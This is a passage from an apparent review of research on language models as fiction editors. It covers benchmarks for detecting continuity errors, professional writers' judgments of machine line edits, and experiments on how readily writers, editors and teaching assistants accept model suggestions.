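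In one real example, refugees walk along a road on a late October afternoon, and a few paragraphs later they plod through "morning mist" under "blooming branches".

The main test, FlawedFictions, has 207 altered stories and 207 originals, mostly under 1,200 words. A second test has 200 stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words. In one task, the model only decides whether a story contains a continuity error. In the other, it must also identify the sentence with the error and the sentence it contradicts. A model gets full credit for an unaltered story if it reports no error, so a program that always reports "no error" scores about 0.50 on both tasks.

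| | Short stories: error or not | Short stories: with location | Longer stories: error or not | Longer stories: with location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| o1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| English students | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |

The students were nine undergraduates who read a sample of 50 stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched them on short stories, but on longer ones it did worse at the second task than a program that never finds anything. It flagged 77% of the altered stories but located the planted contradiction in only 33%, so many of its correct verdicts rested on the wrong evidence. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did no better on the short stories at a higher reasoning setting. These models date from 2024 and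 early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Models mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction, miscounted the characters still alive, and flagged magic in fairy tales as an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrongly reported an error in a story where a character vows not to try any suit more than once, then tries several different suits. People mostly went wrong by overlooking a detail.

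Some apparent false alarms were real errors. Sclar and colleagues had people check 37 errors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported in unaltered stories, and the checkers judged eight of them legitimate. The researchers left the stories with those eight errors out of the final scores.

### A pair of quotations for every warning

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker, built for the test ConStory-Bench, that searches a story for five kinds of error, divided into 19 subtypes: timeline and plot, characterization, the rules and geography of the story world, factual details such as names and eye color, and narrative style, such as a slip from "I" to "she". OpenAI's o4-mini first extracts suspicious passages of each kind, then compares them in pairs. For each contradiction, it quotes the two passages, gives their positions and explains the conflict, so an editor can judge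 most warnings without opening the manuscript.

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found an average of about 14% of the errors according to the paper's table and 17% according to its text. Li and colleagues conclude that the checker is more comprehensive and reliable than human judgment. But the novelists were paid a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days, so the test did not compare the checker with careful copyediting.

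The study scored the checker and the novelists against the planted errors, but didn't measure how often they agreed with each other. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* directly compared an automatic ConStory judge with human readers on 36 machine-written stories with no planted errors. The readers confirmed only four of the eight errors that the judge flagged, and found one that it had missed. Eight flags are too few for a reliable percentage, but a drop in precision would be expected. The planted set had five errors per story and these stories had very few, and false alarms make up more of the warnings when there are fewer real errors to find.

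Counts also depend heavily on how the checker works. Li and colleagues used o4-mini as the checker and found about 0.5 errors per 10,000 words in stories by DeepSeek-V3.2. Wan and Chen used the same error types with a newer checker and modified instructions, and found about 6 per 10,000 words in stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in one go. The stories also differed in length, but the newer DeepSeek model is unlikely to have made errors ten times as often.

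A small error in the instructions can cause a model to miss many faults. Wan and Chen's prompt told the judge to report only contradictions after a marker in the text. They tested it on 20 stories, once with the marker and once without. The judge caught about 91% of the confirmed problems found in either run when the marker was present, and about 38% when it was missing. An editor who gets few warnings because of a faulty prompt could easily conclude that the manuscript has few problems.

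ConStory-Bench consists of 2,000 prompts that ask models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The checker most often found factual and timeline errors in these stories. The paper tabulates the positions of seven subtypes of error. For six of them, the story established the fact 20% to 24% of the way through on average and contradicted it 34% to 49% of the way through. The average gap was widest for contradictions of geography, at 31% of the story's length. It was only 5% for errors of perspective, so a tool could look for those within a single scene.

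These positions come from errors that models made and the checker caught. A novelist who revises chapter two after finishing chapter thirty may leave errors in very different places. In two Qwen models, passages with errors had 12% to 19% higher entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty in predicting each next word. When a model wrote the draft, as in post-editing, a drafting tool could mark high-entropy passages for closer reading.

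### Whole novels

*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on texts closer in length to those in real editing work. The researchers had models invent short backstories for characters in 13 novels, and people who knew the books well judged whether each backstory was consistent with the novel. One backstory has Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, born in London, but in the novel he was born in Cambridge. Most cases need more thought than this. For example, the annotators rejected a backstory in which the Abbé Faria of *The Count of Monte Cristo* studies an Indian medical text and becomes an expert on poisons, because he never shows any such expertise in the novel. The researchers estimate that 88% of the 795 cases need evidence from more than one part of the book.

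The task closely resembles checking a flashback that a novelist adds to a finished draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models, with 65.1 on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed contradictions and false alarms. People scored 81.7 on a subset.

But Gemini got that score without any of the book's text in its prompt, relying on what it had memorized in training. With 40 retrieved passages, its score fell to 60.7. No model has memorized a new manuscript, so the higher score is little evidence of how well Gemini would edit one. An earlier test, NoCha, used claims about recently published novels to limit this problem, but Yu and colleagues report that models have since largely solved its public part. They warn that newer models inevitably become familiar with such books.

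Results from 2026 are more encouraging. Claude Opus 4.8 did well in the Pocket FM test even with all the earlier chapters in its prompt. Wan and Chen planted explicit contradictions in long stories and found that their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, detected them as reliably when the preceding text ran to 100,000 words. But both tests narrowed the search, and neither shows that a model can detect that a character's whole history makes no sense.

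### What a miss and a false alarm cost

FlawedFictions gives enough detail to estimate how a checker's tendency to flag stories would affect an editor. On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 83% of those with a planted error and about 31% of the unaltered ones. The figures were 42% and about 2% for o1, and 64% and about 12% for the students. Half the test stories had a planted error, far more than an editor would expect in a manuscript.

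Suppose instead that an editor divides a 90,000-word novel into 120 passages, each about as long as a short test story, and that six of them contain a contradiction. At the same rates, the results would be:

| | Flawed passages flagged (of 6) | Sound passages flagged (of 114) | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 35 | 12% |
| o1 | 2.5 | 2 | 56% |
| English students | 3.8 | 14 | 22% |

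On the test itself, 73% of Claude's warnings were right, but in this example only 12% are, even though the checker is exactly as good. The example favors the checker in one way, because it ignores contradictions between passages, the kind a novel is most likely to have.

Even so, Claude's forty warnings might be more useful. If each comes with two quotations and takes two minutes to check, the editor spends about 70 minutes on the false ones, in a copyedit that takes at least 30 hours. The 2.5 extra errors that Claude finds could otherwise reach readers. But after twenty false alarms, the editor might start dismissing warnings unread, including the real ones. Accepting a false alarm can also harm the story. If Tom lies about where he was on the night of the fire, a "correction" that makes his two accounts agree removes the clue that he is lying.

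A tool that comments on structure should raise fewer points and be surer of them, because structural criticism is harder to check. To check "the middle drags", an editor has to reread the middle rather than compare two quotations, and if she wrongly agrees, the author may spend a month rewriting it. The results on the biggest problem suggest that the tested models were weak in this area.

### From planted faults to a real manuscript

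Planted faults differ from an author's own mistakes in ways that could make a test too easy. The program that makes FlawedFictions plants faults by rewriting old tales with a modern model, and the new text sometimes doesn't match the style of the original. In an Irish ghost story told in dialect, for example, girls appear with "their faces filled with concern". A model might flag this passage because the style changes, without noticing that the narrator said earlier that he never saw the girls again.

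Sclar and colleagues checked for something like this by replacing the unaltered stories with other error-free examples. When these were stories that a model had completely rewritten, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as before, which suggests that they weren't just detecting machine-written text. When the examples were altered stories in which GPT-4o had added an explanation for the contradiction, both scored much lower. Nobody had checked that the explanations worked, so some of those stories may still have contained errors. But if most did work, the models were failing to recognize that the story had resolved the contradiction, as novels often do, sometimes hundreds of pages later.

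A real draft also has many faults at once, and researchers can't easily plant some of them, such as a heroine with underdeveloped motives or a subplot that starts too late.

A publisher could run a more realistic test by giving the tool one of its novels as it stood before copyediting and comparing the warnings with the copyeditor's queries to the author. The faults would be real, the text would be full length, and the model could not rely on memory if the manuscript were unpublished. The copyeditor will have missed some faults, so someone would need to check the tool's extra warnings before counting them as false.

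## Professional writers and editors judge machine edits

Unlike a deliberately inserted error, a weak sentence has no single correct fix, so professional writers and editors have to judge how well a model revises it.

### What eighteen writers changed

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) present LAMP, a collection of 8,035 edits that 18 professional writers made to 1,057 machine-written paragraphs. The researchers started from published paragraphs, more than three-quarters of them fiction from *The New Yorker* and the rest travel, food, personal and advice writing. GPT-4o turned each one into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a new paragraph from the instruction, averaging 205 words. The researchers prompted these models to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

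The writers all had training in creative writing. They could mark any span of text, rewrite or delete it, and label the fault. The labels came from an earlier round, in which eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and named the faults in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven.

| Fault | The model's wording | The writer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cliché | "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | "This time, though, she was alone." |
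| Unnecessary exposition | "a concrete behemoth that cast long shadows" | "cast a long shadow" |
| Purple prose | "The sobs emerged from this deep well of unspoken expectations" | "She cried." |
| Poor sentence structure | "Z.'s laughter grew louder, his words slurring together like a sloppy melody" | "He laughed more loudly. His words started to slur" |
| Lack of specific detail | "a series of whispered concerns among his colleagues" | "Pain was Dr. Arthur Steiger's forte." |
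| Awkward wording | "the sky seemed to hover between dawn and dusk" | "the sky hovered between dawn and dusk" |
| Inconsistent tense | "The first snowflakes began to drift down" | "The first snowflakes drifted down" |

Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. These proportions were similar for all three models, as were the writers' ratings of the unedited paragraphs. Despite the instruction to be original, the word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of those paragraphs.

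The table's labels are less exact than they look. In the last row, both versions are in the past tense, and the writer only cut "began to". When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, all three objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché, but one changed it to "The numbers stared back" and the other wrote a new image. The third deleted it as redundant. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), five professional copy-editors marked faults in news articles and answers to questions, and they too disagreed more about terms and how thoroughly to label than about which passages were bad.

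Most of the LAMP edits replaced wording with text of similar length. About 70% of the edits that weren't deletions kept roughly the same meaning, according to an automatic measure whose cutoff the researchers admit is fairly arbitrary. Other edits added new facts. One writer replaced a model's phrase, "unsaid words that floated between them", with "She hadn't told them her boyfriend was black". The new line is much better, but an editor who invented such a fact in a client's novel would be taking over the author's job. The writer was free to do so here only because the paragraph had no human author.

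### Marking a span, then rewriting it

Chakrabarty and colleagues then had models edit in two steps, much like Soylent's find and fix stages. In the first step, the model is given a few paragraphs in which a writer has marked and labeled the faults, then marks and labels the faults in a new paragraph. In the second, it rewrites each marked span. Each kind of fault has its own prompt, with a definition and 25 examples of writers' repairs. A program then replaces the old spans with the new ones and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

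To score the first step, the researchers used span precision:

> span precision = characters that both the model and the writer marked ÷ all characters that the model marked

Suppose the model marks two spans in this sentence, "in the failing light" (20 characters) and "a quiet testament to her grief" (30 characters):

> Marta stood at the window in the failing light, a quiet testament to her grief.

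If the writer marked only the second, the model's precision is 30/50, or 0.60.

The best models scored 0.46, not far below the 0.57 that the three writers who edited the same paragraphs scored against each other. When a match also required the same label, the best models scored 0.21 and the writers 0.23. Showing the models 25 marked paragraphs worked no better than showing them five.

Precision doesn't count the faults a model fails to mark. A model that marked only the "quiet testament" would score 1.0, even if the writer had found nine other faults in the paragraph. The score also depends on how much the writer marked, because random marks will often match the writer's if the writer marked most of the paragraph.

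### The blind ranking

Twelve of the 18 writers then ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, a writer's edit and a machine edit. The versions came in random order without labels, and nobody judged a paragraph they had seen before. Three writers ranked each set, which gave 600 rankings. For 100 of the paragraphs, the model chose its own spans to rewrite. For the other 100, it rewrote the spans that the human editor had marked. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best and 3 is worst:

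| Who marked the spans for the machine edit | Writer's edit | Machine edit | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1.47 | 1.99 | 2.55 |
| A writer | 1.53 | 1.99 | 2.47 |

The judges ranked the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the unedited paragraph last 60% of the time. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.505 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

Machine edits did not rank higher on average when a professional had marked the passages to fix. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the models' weakness is in rewriting faults rather than finding them. This is probably right for faults of style, but the evidence is indirect. Edits made with and without a professional's marks were never ranked together, so a rewrite could get noticeably better and still come second to the writer's version every time. A writer may also mark a span because she already has a better line in mind,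 which the model doesn't see.

The result is nearly the opposite of the one for planted faults, where models often gave sensible advice but missed the fault itself. This may be because the writers made about eight edits to each of these paragraphs, so there are many places a model could improve, while a story with two swapped sentences has only one.

In their rewrites, models did well with purple prose, which mostly needs simplifying. For example, "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" became "he remained confused". They did much worse when a passage needed a specific detail. One paragraph described a man who "tips generously but modestly, as if acknowledging a pact of respect". The model changed this to "generously yet with restraint, honoring a mutual respect", which is just as vague, while the writer changed it to "always leaving a 22% tip". In another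 passage, about a woman kept awake by a noise, the writer added the thought that someone else must be awake too. The model described the noise as "lulling her into a trance-like state".

The study used single paragraphs written by 2024 models, so it can't show how well a model edits a chapter or how well 2026 models edit. All the judges had also worked through many paragraphs with the same list of seven faults, which may have taught them to dislike the same things. The biggest limit for fiction editing is that models wrote the paragraphs. Cutting ornament from model-written prose usually helps, but a human novelist may have used ornament on purpose.

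### How much to change

An editor also has to know when to stop making changes. *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) compared how much experts and models change a text. It used 2,187 texts by ten small and medium-sized open models, including open-ended writing, summaries and answers to questions. A team of 25 experienced editors revised each text once, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each revised it under three prompts.

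The editors' guidelines and two of the three prompts recommended changing 20% to 40% of the text. On average, the editors changed 70%, GPT-4o 60% and Llama 80%. Artemova and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble controlling how much they edit. But the editors also exceeded the recommended range, and some explained that rewriting a whole section could work better than repairing it.

The lengths differ more. The open-ended texts averaged 306 tokens before editing, 278 after human editing, and 116 after editing by either model. At that rate, an editor who asked for a polish would get back less than half the scene. The models' versions of the long texts in the rewriting category also averaged 112 to 116 tokens, so a cap on output length may explain part of the cut.

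Artemova and colleagues built the collection to test programs that detect machine-written text, and it includes no ranking of the edits by quality. The detectors often missed machine-written text that a human had edited, but they rarely labeled a model's edit as human work.

### Machine edits to a human author's story

Four Australian editors, Day, Otmar and colleagues (2024), tested ChatGPT on the harder case, a literary story by a human author. For *Can ChatGPT edit fiction?*, they gave the free version three successive drafts of "The Ninch", by one of the four, Rose Michael. In the story, a mother watches her sea-loving daughter, with hints that the girl may be a selkie, a seal that can take human form. At the end, the mother pinches the skin between her own toes.

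Human editors had already worked on every draft, which gave the four a basis for comparison. According to their article in The Conversation, the fiction editor of the journal *Overland* rejected the first draft but explained that quotations about drowning were creating the unease the narrator should have created, and that the narrator's emotions near the end didn't fit the situation. A freelance editor read the second draft and pushed Michael to rework the last sentence until they were both satisfied. The journal *Meanjin*, which published the third, changed very little. Its typesetter asked about the quotation marks around a line that had become a new paragraph, because a reader might think someone else was speaking.

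*Ethics and the use of generative AI in professional editing* (Otmar, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reprints ChatGPT's twelve suggestions for the first draft, which include more description, more dialogue, shorter sentences, a clearer ending and a new title. The editors thought most of these were reasonable but felt that they would suit almost any story. Their most telling complaint is that ChatGPT gave very similar lists for the second and third drafts, even though Michael had fixed the problems that the human editors found.

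The next request produced a much shorter story. The "southern selkie going home" became a girl holding up "a shiny fish", and the Australian spelling became American. New lines included "little did I know" and "a sense of unease washed over me". Chakrabarty and colleagues also list "a sense of unease" among the stock phrases of machine prose.

ChatGPT did better when the editors asked it only to correct tense, spelling and punctuation. The result looked much like a human editor's tracked changes, although ChatGPT padded some of Michael's lean sentences with prepositions and articles. It had also flagged the story for mixing past and present tense, but the editors checked every verb and found the tenses correct and the shifts clear.

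Day and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made the story worse. They knew which edits came from the machine, one of them had written the story, and all four are paid to do the job they were testing. The editors say they asked ChatGPT to rework the text, but the prompt printed in the article is only a request for places where the pace or imagery needs work. A clearer prompt might have produced a more restrained edit. Their verdict is an informed opinion about one story and one early model, but any reader can see that the edit turned the selkie into a fish. A model can remove the point of a story while following ordinary writing advice, though a single case can't show how often that happens.

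Newer models still shift human prose in a consistent direction. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal narratives and measured 13 features of style. All three made the writing more polished and less tied to a particular person and situation. Telling them to preserve the writer's voice reduced the shift by 32% but didn't change its direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a similar test on 86 essays that people had revised in 2021, before ChatGPT, in response to expert comments. When models revised the same essays using the same comments, their versions differed greatly from both the original drafts and the human revisions.

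Both studies give a line editor good reason not to trust a prompt such as "keep the author's voice", but they rely on computed measures of non-fiction, so they can't show that the edits made the writing worse. Human revision may not fully restore a writer's voice either, since Baumler and colleagues found that when ordinary users revised model drafts, the results stayed closer to the model's style than to the users' own.

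### Training on writers' edits

All these models worked from a prompt. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) followed up the LAMP study in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, this time using the writers' edits as training data. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to mark and rewrite faulty spans. They also trained a small separate model, the scorer, to predict how highly a professional would rate a text.

The researchers needed the scorer because general-purpose models were poor judges of prose. They assembled 4,729 pairs of texts in which people, mostly experts, had chosen the better one. Guessing would get half of them right. GPT-4o got 41%, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 got 52% and 64%, and the trained scorer got 74%.

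GPT-4o fell below chance because it tended to prefer machine prose. In one set that paired human and machine texts, it picked the better one only 7.5% of the time. In an example from the paper, a model chose its own restaurant scene over one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. This preference is a problem for any tool that lets a model judge whether its own edit has improved the author's sentence.

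A related weakness is that part of the scorer's success may come from recognizing machine prose. Pangram, a commercial program for detecting machine text, got 65% of the pairs right without any training in judging quality. The scorer also lost its advantage over o1 when humans had written both texts, which is the comparison that matters most for a human author's manuscript. It got 67% of those pairs right, and o1 got 69%.

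To test the editing, the researchers had the trained models produce 20 edits of each of 100 machine-written drafts, covering fiction, non-fiction and marketing. The scorer threw out any edit it rated below the draft and picked the best of the rest. Nine professional writers then ranked three versions:

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| The edit that the scorer picked | 1.58 |
| One of the remaining edits, chosen at random | 2.09 |
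| The first draft | 2.26 |

A randomly chosen edit was only slightly better than no edit, even after the scorer removed the worst ones. Most of the gain came from generating many edits and choosing well among them. This refines the earlier finding about rewriting, because although a typical machine rewrite is weak, a batch of twenty often contains a good one.

In an editing tool, a scorer like this could spare the editor from reading all twenty, though she would still have to treat close scores as ties. Individual writers preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the two scores were within half a point on the ten-point scale, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. The ranking also included no human edits, so it can't show how much of the gap with professionals the training closed. The researchers say the results are nowhere near expert quality.

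### Training on an author's books

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) trained a model on literary books instead of edits, which had a much bigger effect. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading graduate programs in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors. For each excerpt of 200 to 450 words, the writer received a summary of a real passage, a description of the author's style and 20 samples of that style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material in a prompt. The writers then compared pairs of human and machine excerpts, never including their own, without knowing which was which. They preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of the pairs.

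The researchers then bought the e-books of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into excerpts. GPT-4o summarized each excerpt, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left the passage used in the imitation task out of the training data. The expert judges now preferred the machine excerpt in 62% of the pairs for quality and 81% for closeness to the author's style. The 131 non-expert readers, who had already preferred the machine excerpt for quality in 56% of the pairs, now preferred it in 69%. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a companion paper, reports that the researchers registered their main questions in advance, which makes it less likely that they went looking for a striking result afterwards.

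After training on one author's books, GPT-4o wrote short passages that professionals preferred to the work of other professionals. This overturns one conclusion of the LAMP study, which included GPT-4o among its three models. The study had said that a model "simply cannot write without" clichés and had raised the possibility of a quality ceiling for models of that kind. GPT-4o's stock phrases therefore came from its usual training rather than from a fixed limit of the technology.

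The finding that writers edit better than models still stands, because the newer study tested drafting rather than editing. The model worked from a detailed summary, so it didn't have to invent a plot or respect sentences an author had already written. The human writers it was compared with were imitating someone else's voice. Judges saw the author's original only as a reference for style. The researchers left it out of the quality comparison because judges might have recognized it, so the study can't show how the model's prose compares with the author's own.

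The obvious next step for editing would be to train a model on a novelist's earlier books and have it suggest line edits in her style. First-time novelists have no earlier books to train on, and a novelist trying to change her style may not want edits that pull her back to the old one. A blind comparison on an unpublished manuscript, with the author among the judges, would show whether the suggestions are good.

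Suggestions in the author's style would also be harder to review. Chakrabarty and Dhillon think the experts had been using clichés and ornate phrasing to tell the machine excerpts from the human ones, and that training on the books removed those clues. In interviews afterwards, several writers said they no longer trusted themselves to spot machine prose. One wondered whether they had chosen the easier read over the more unusual one. An editor who dismisses suggestions because they sound like ChatGPT would need another reason, such as how the new sentence affects the scene.

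## Experiments on how readily people accept model suggestions

Researchers can study how people decide whether to accept a model's suggestions by logging each suggestion and what the person does with it. Most of these experiments use emails, essays or story outlines, and few check whether the accepted suggestions were good.

### Choosing from five continuations

CoAuthor is a collection of writing sessions with GPT-3 from 2022, before ChatGPT. When writers asked the model for help, they picked one of its continuations 75.7% of the time for stories and 67.6% of the time for essays. These rates are high for a model that would look very weak today, but they are probably due in large part to how Lee and colleagues set up the sessions.

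Writers saw suggestions only when they pressed a key to request them, and they then had five to choose from. Suppose each continuation has a 25% chance of being good enough to use, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the five is good enough is:

> 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

When each request returns five continuations, a writer who would reject three suggestions in four could still accept something on 76% of requests. That figure is approximate because it treats the continuations as independent, and continuations of the same text often resemble each other. If the researchers had counted each continuation separately, the story writers' acceptance rate would have been only about 15%.

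The 63 writers were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and their instructions required them to collaborate with the system. According to *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), a later analysis of the same data, they had first passed a qualification round that checked whether they knew how to write with AI. A novelist who is free to ignore the tool may well accept fewer of its suggestions.

An acceptance also doesn't mean the suggestion was good. Lee and colleagues counted spelling and grammar errors in the final texts and found slightly fewer in GPT-3's sentences (0.033 per word) than in the writers' own (0.037). But this comparison included only the GPT-3 sentences that writers kept, and error counts don't measure the quality of a story. One writer accepted a suggestion that misspelled "imminent" as "emminent" and then had to fix it, but the suggestion still counts as accepted.

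Some accepted sentences also affect a story much more than others, but the acceptance rate counts them all equally. One writer accepted a sentence that mentioned a "Dr. John" and built the next part of the plot around his vacation.

### Wrong facts in a travel email

Laban and colleagues tested InkSync on a task that was easier to score. They analyzed the work of 52 people, who had five minutes to edit each of three template emails from an imaginary travel agency. The participants had to correct the language, make it more formal, and add recommendations that suited the destination and the traveler. Each person used three of six interfaces, of which one had no AI and five used GPT-4.

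| Interface | Errors and informal phrases left | Tailored recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.9 | 2.9 |
| Chat, with edits copied in by hand | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| Chat, with edits shown in the text | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Comment and Brainstorm | 12.0 | 5.1 |
| Markers | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| All four functions | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The Markers, which check for problems in the background, did the most to correct the language. People who used the ordinary chat left as many errors as people with no AI, probably because they spent their five minutes on recommendations. Showing the chat's edits in the text seemed to help a little, but the differences were not statistically significant.

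Some of the new recommendations were wrong, such as a visit to a zoo that had closed in 2017. About 15% of the emails that people edited with a conversational function contained a major factual error, compared with 6% of the others. These figures are minimums because the researchers relied partly on software to find errors.

A second experiment tested whether 35 people would accept suggestions that the researchers knew to be wrong. GPT-4 alternated between its normal instructions and instructions to introduce subtle factual errors. Participants edited emails about Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the mostly American group was unlikely to know well. They edited one email without help checking facts. For another, InkSync warned them about edits that added information and offered ready-made search queries.

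| Average per email | Without warnings | With warnings and search queries |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Wrong edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of wrong edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

People accepted about three-quarters of the wrong edits without help, and still accepted more than half with it. The number they accepted fell by about a quarter, from 2.3 to 1.7. The paper's introduction describes this as a 44% reduction, but 44% is the share of wrong edits that people rejected when they had help.

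The participants then audited emails that people had already edited. With both the warnings and an audit, people kept out or caught 73% of the wrong edits. The paper's claim that InkSync helps people detect and avoid three times as many errors is based on this figure, which is about three times 23%. The other 27% got through, which at 3.1 wrong suggestions per email leaves nearly one false statement in each, on average.

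The results table lists how many accurate edits GPT-4 suggested but not how many of them people accepted, so the warnings could have worked partly by making people suspicious of everything. InkSync attaches the same warning to true and false additions, so an editor who dismissed every flagged edit would reject a lot of useful material along with the errors. The participants also appear to have first done the task without warnings, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

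### Commenting on another person's essay

In CoAuthor and InkSync, the person who accepted a suggestion was also producing the text, whereas an editor usually comments on someone else's writing and leaves the author to revise it. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this arrangement, a trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan.

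The students wrote two essays during the semester and revised each one after an assistant commented on it. The researchers randomly chose which assistants would use a tool called FeedbackWriter for the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second. The comparison group used nearly the same interface, with the same rubric (the list of points an essay should cover) but no AI suggestions.

For each of about 35 rubric items, FeedbackWriter uses GPT-4o to highlight the relevant sentences, judge whether the essay meets the requirement and draft a comment. The teaching assistant also sees any stock comment from earlier semesters. The AI's judgment stands unless the assistant changes it, but the comment box stays empty until the assistant fills it.

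The logs allow at least three different acceptance rates:

| What counts as acceptance | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant leaves the AI's judgment unchanged | 21,523 of 24,270 | 88.7% |
| A comment to a student starts from an AI draft | 3,141 of 6,121 | 51.3% |
| Assistant uses an AI draft | 3,141 of about 24,850 | about 13% |

The last row is an estimate because it assumes one draft per rubric item. All three rates describe the same 11 people using the same tool. Many of the unused drafts praised something the student had already got right, and few students would want 35 comments, so the low rate doesn't mean that seven in eight drafts were bad.

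In interviews, the assistants said they liked the AI's drafts because they were specific and hinted at the answer without giving it away, which they found hard to do themselves. They trusted the stock comments more because the instructor had approved them. They edited about 18% of the AI and stock comments they inserted. For example, a student had called two kinds of milk "substitutes", but the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The AI's hint was too general for such a near miss, so the assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?"

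Other changes were closer to developmental editing. When a student had missed a whole concept, assistants replaced several detailed comments with one about the underlying problem. They also shortened comments because students skip long ones. They rarely asked the AI for another draft, since typing the correction was easier.

Lu and colleagues had an expert check the same AI process on a separate sample of 60 essays. The two agreed on 84.6% of 2,100 judgments, so about 15% of the AI's judgments were wrong by the expert's standard. In the essays the assistants reviewed, they overturned 11.3% of the AI's judgments. If the two sets of essays were similar, the assistants left at least 4 in every 100 judgments wrong, even if they never overturned a correct one.

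The students who received AI-assisted comments wrote better revisions. Their average score rose from 47% to 69%, while the comparison group's rose from 50% to 67%. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, the researchers estimated the advantage at 5 percentage points, or about two more rubric items. But the students did no better on a later test of the material, and the assistants saved no time.

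GPT-4o also scored the revisions, using the same process that had judged the drafts and suggested the comments. Revisions that followed its advice may therefore have scored higher with GPT-4o than they would have with human readers. The AI-assisted feedback was much longer, at 286 words per essay versus 157, so students may have benefited partly because it pointed out more problems.

The trial is encouraging for tools that help an editor write comments, but its results depended heavily on the rubric. The assistants overturned more than four judgments per essay on the first assignment and fewer than one on the second, which had a clearer rubric. An editor can't list what a good novel must contain the way an economics instructor can for a good answer, because the best thing about a chapter may be something nobody anticipated.

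### How a suggestion changes the next sentence

CoAuthor's writers saw suggestions only when they asked for them, but many writing programs offer one whenever the writer pauses. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects writers' thinking. The researchers asked 19 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side, offered to continue the text whenever the writer stopped typing for about two seconds.

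Immediately after the session, the participants watched a replay and explained their decisions. Several had stopped working out what they wanted to write and started checking whether they agreed with the assistant. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions critical of it because they "weren't wrong". Another read the suggestions carefully for the first few sentences, then began accepting them without reading to the end.

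The participants still felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion. But even rejected suggestions influenced what they wrote about. Two people who disagreed with the assistant began arguing against its points.

Bhat and colleagues analyzed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment, in which people wrote with a positive assistant, a critical one or none. Those with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. Seeing a suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that people would include that topic in the text they typed themselves by 1.65. For example, if 20% of people would have written about loneliness without seeing a suggestion on it, about 29% would after seeing one.

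Some of the link between the suggestions and what people wrote could come from the writers influencing the assistant, because an assistant that continues a text about loneliness will suggest more about loneliness. Comparing the groups helps show the assistant's influence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the positive one wrote more about global connections, which matches what each assistant tended to suggest.

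An editing tool may push a story in one direction even when the author rejects its suggestions. Suppose a tool suggests that Marta, looking at the buyer's cheque, remember her father teaching her to plough. The author dismisses the sentence as sentimental, then writes a different memory of the father in the same place. The log records a dismissal, even though the scene now stops for a memory the author hadn't planned.

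### Measuring influence without counting clicks

Welzel and Vincent tried to detect this kind of influence by comparing texts. Their 47 participants did an analytical task and a creative one about the O. Henry story, and received an AI suggestion for one of the two. The analytical suggestion was a complete answer, and the creative one was a list of bullet points. The researchers scored the responses for similarity in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment.

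The wording score is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. On the analytical task, it averaged 0.128 for people who had seen the complete answer and 0.104 for people who hadn't. On the creative task, the bullet points made almost no difference (0.087 and 0.082).

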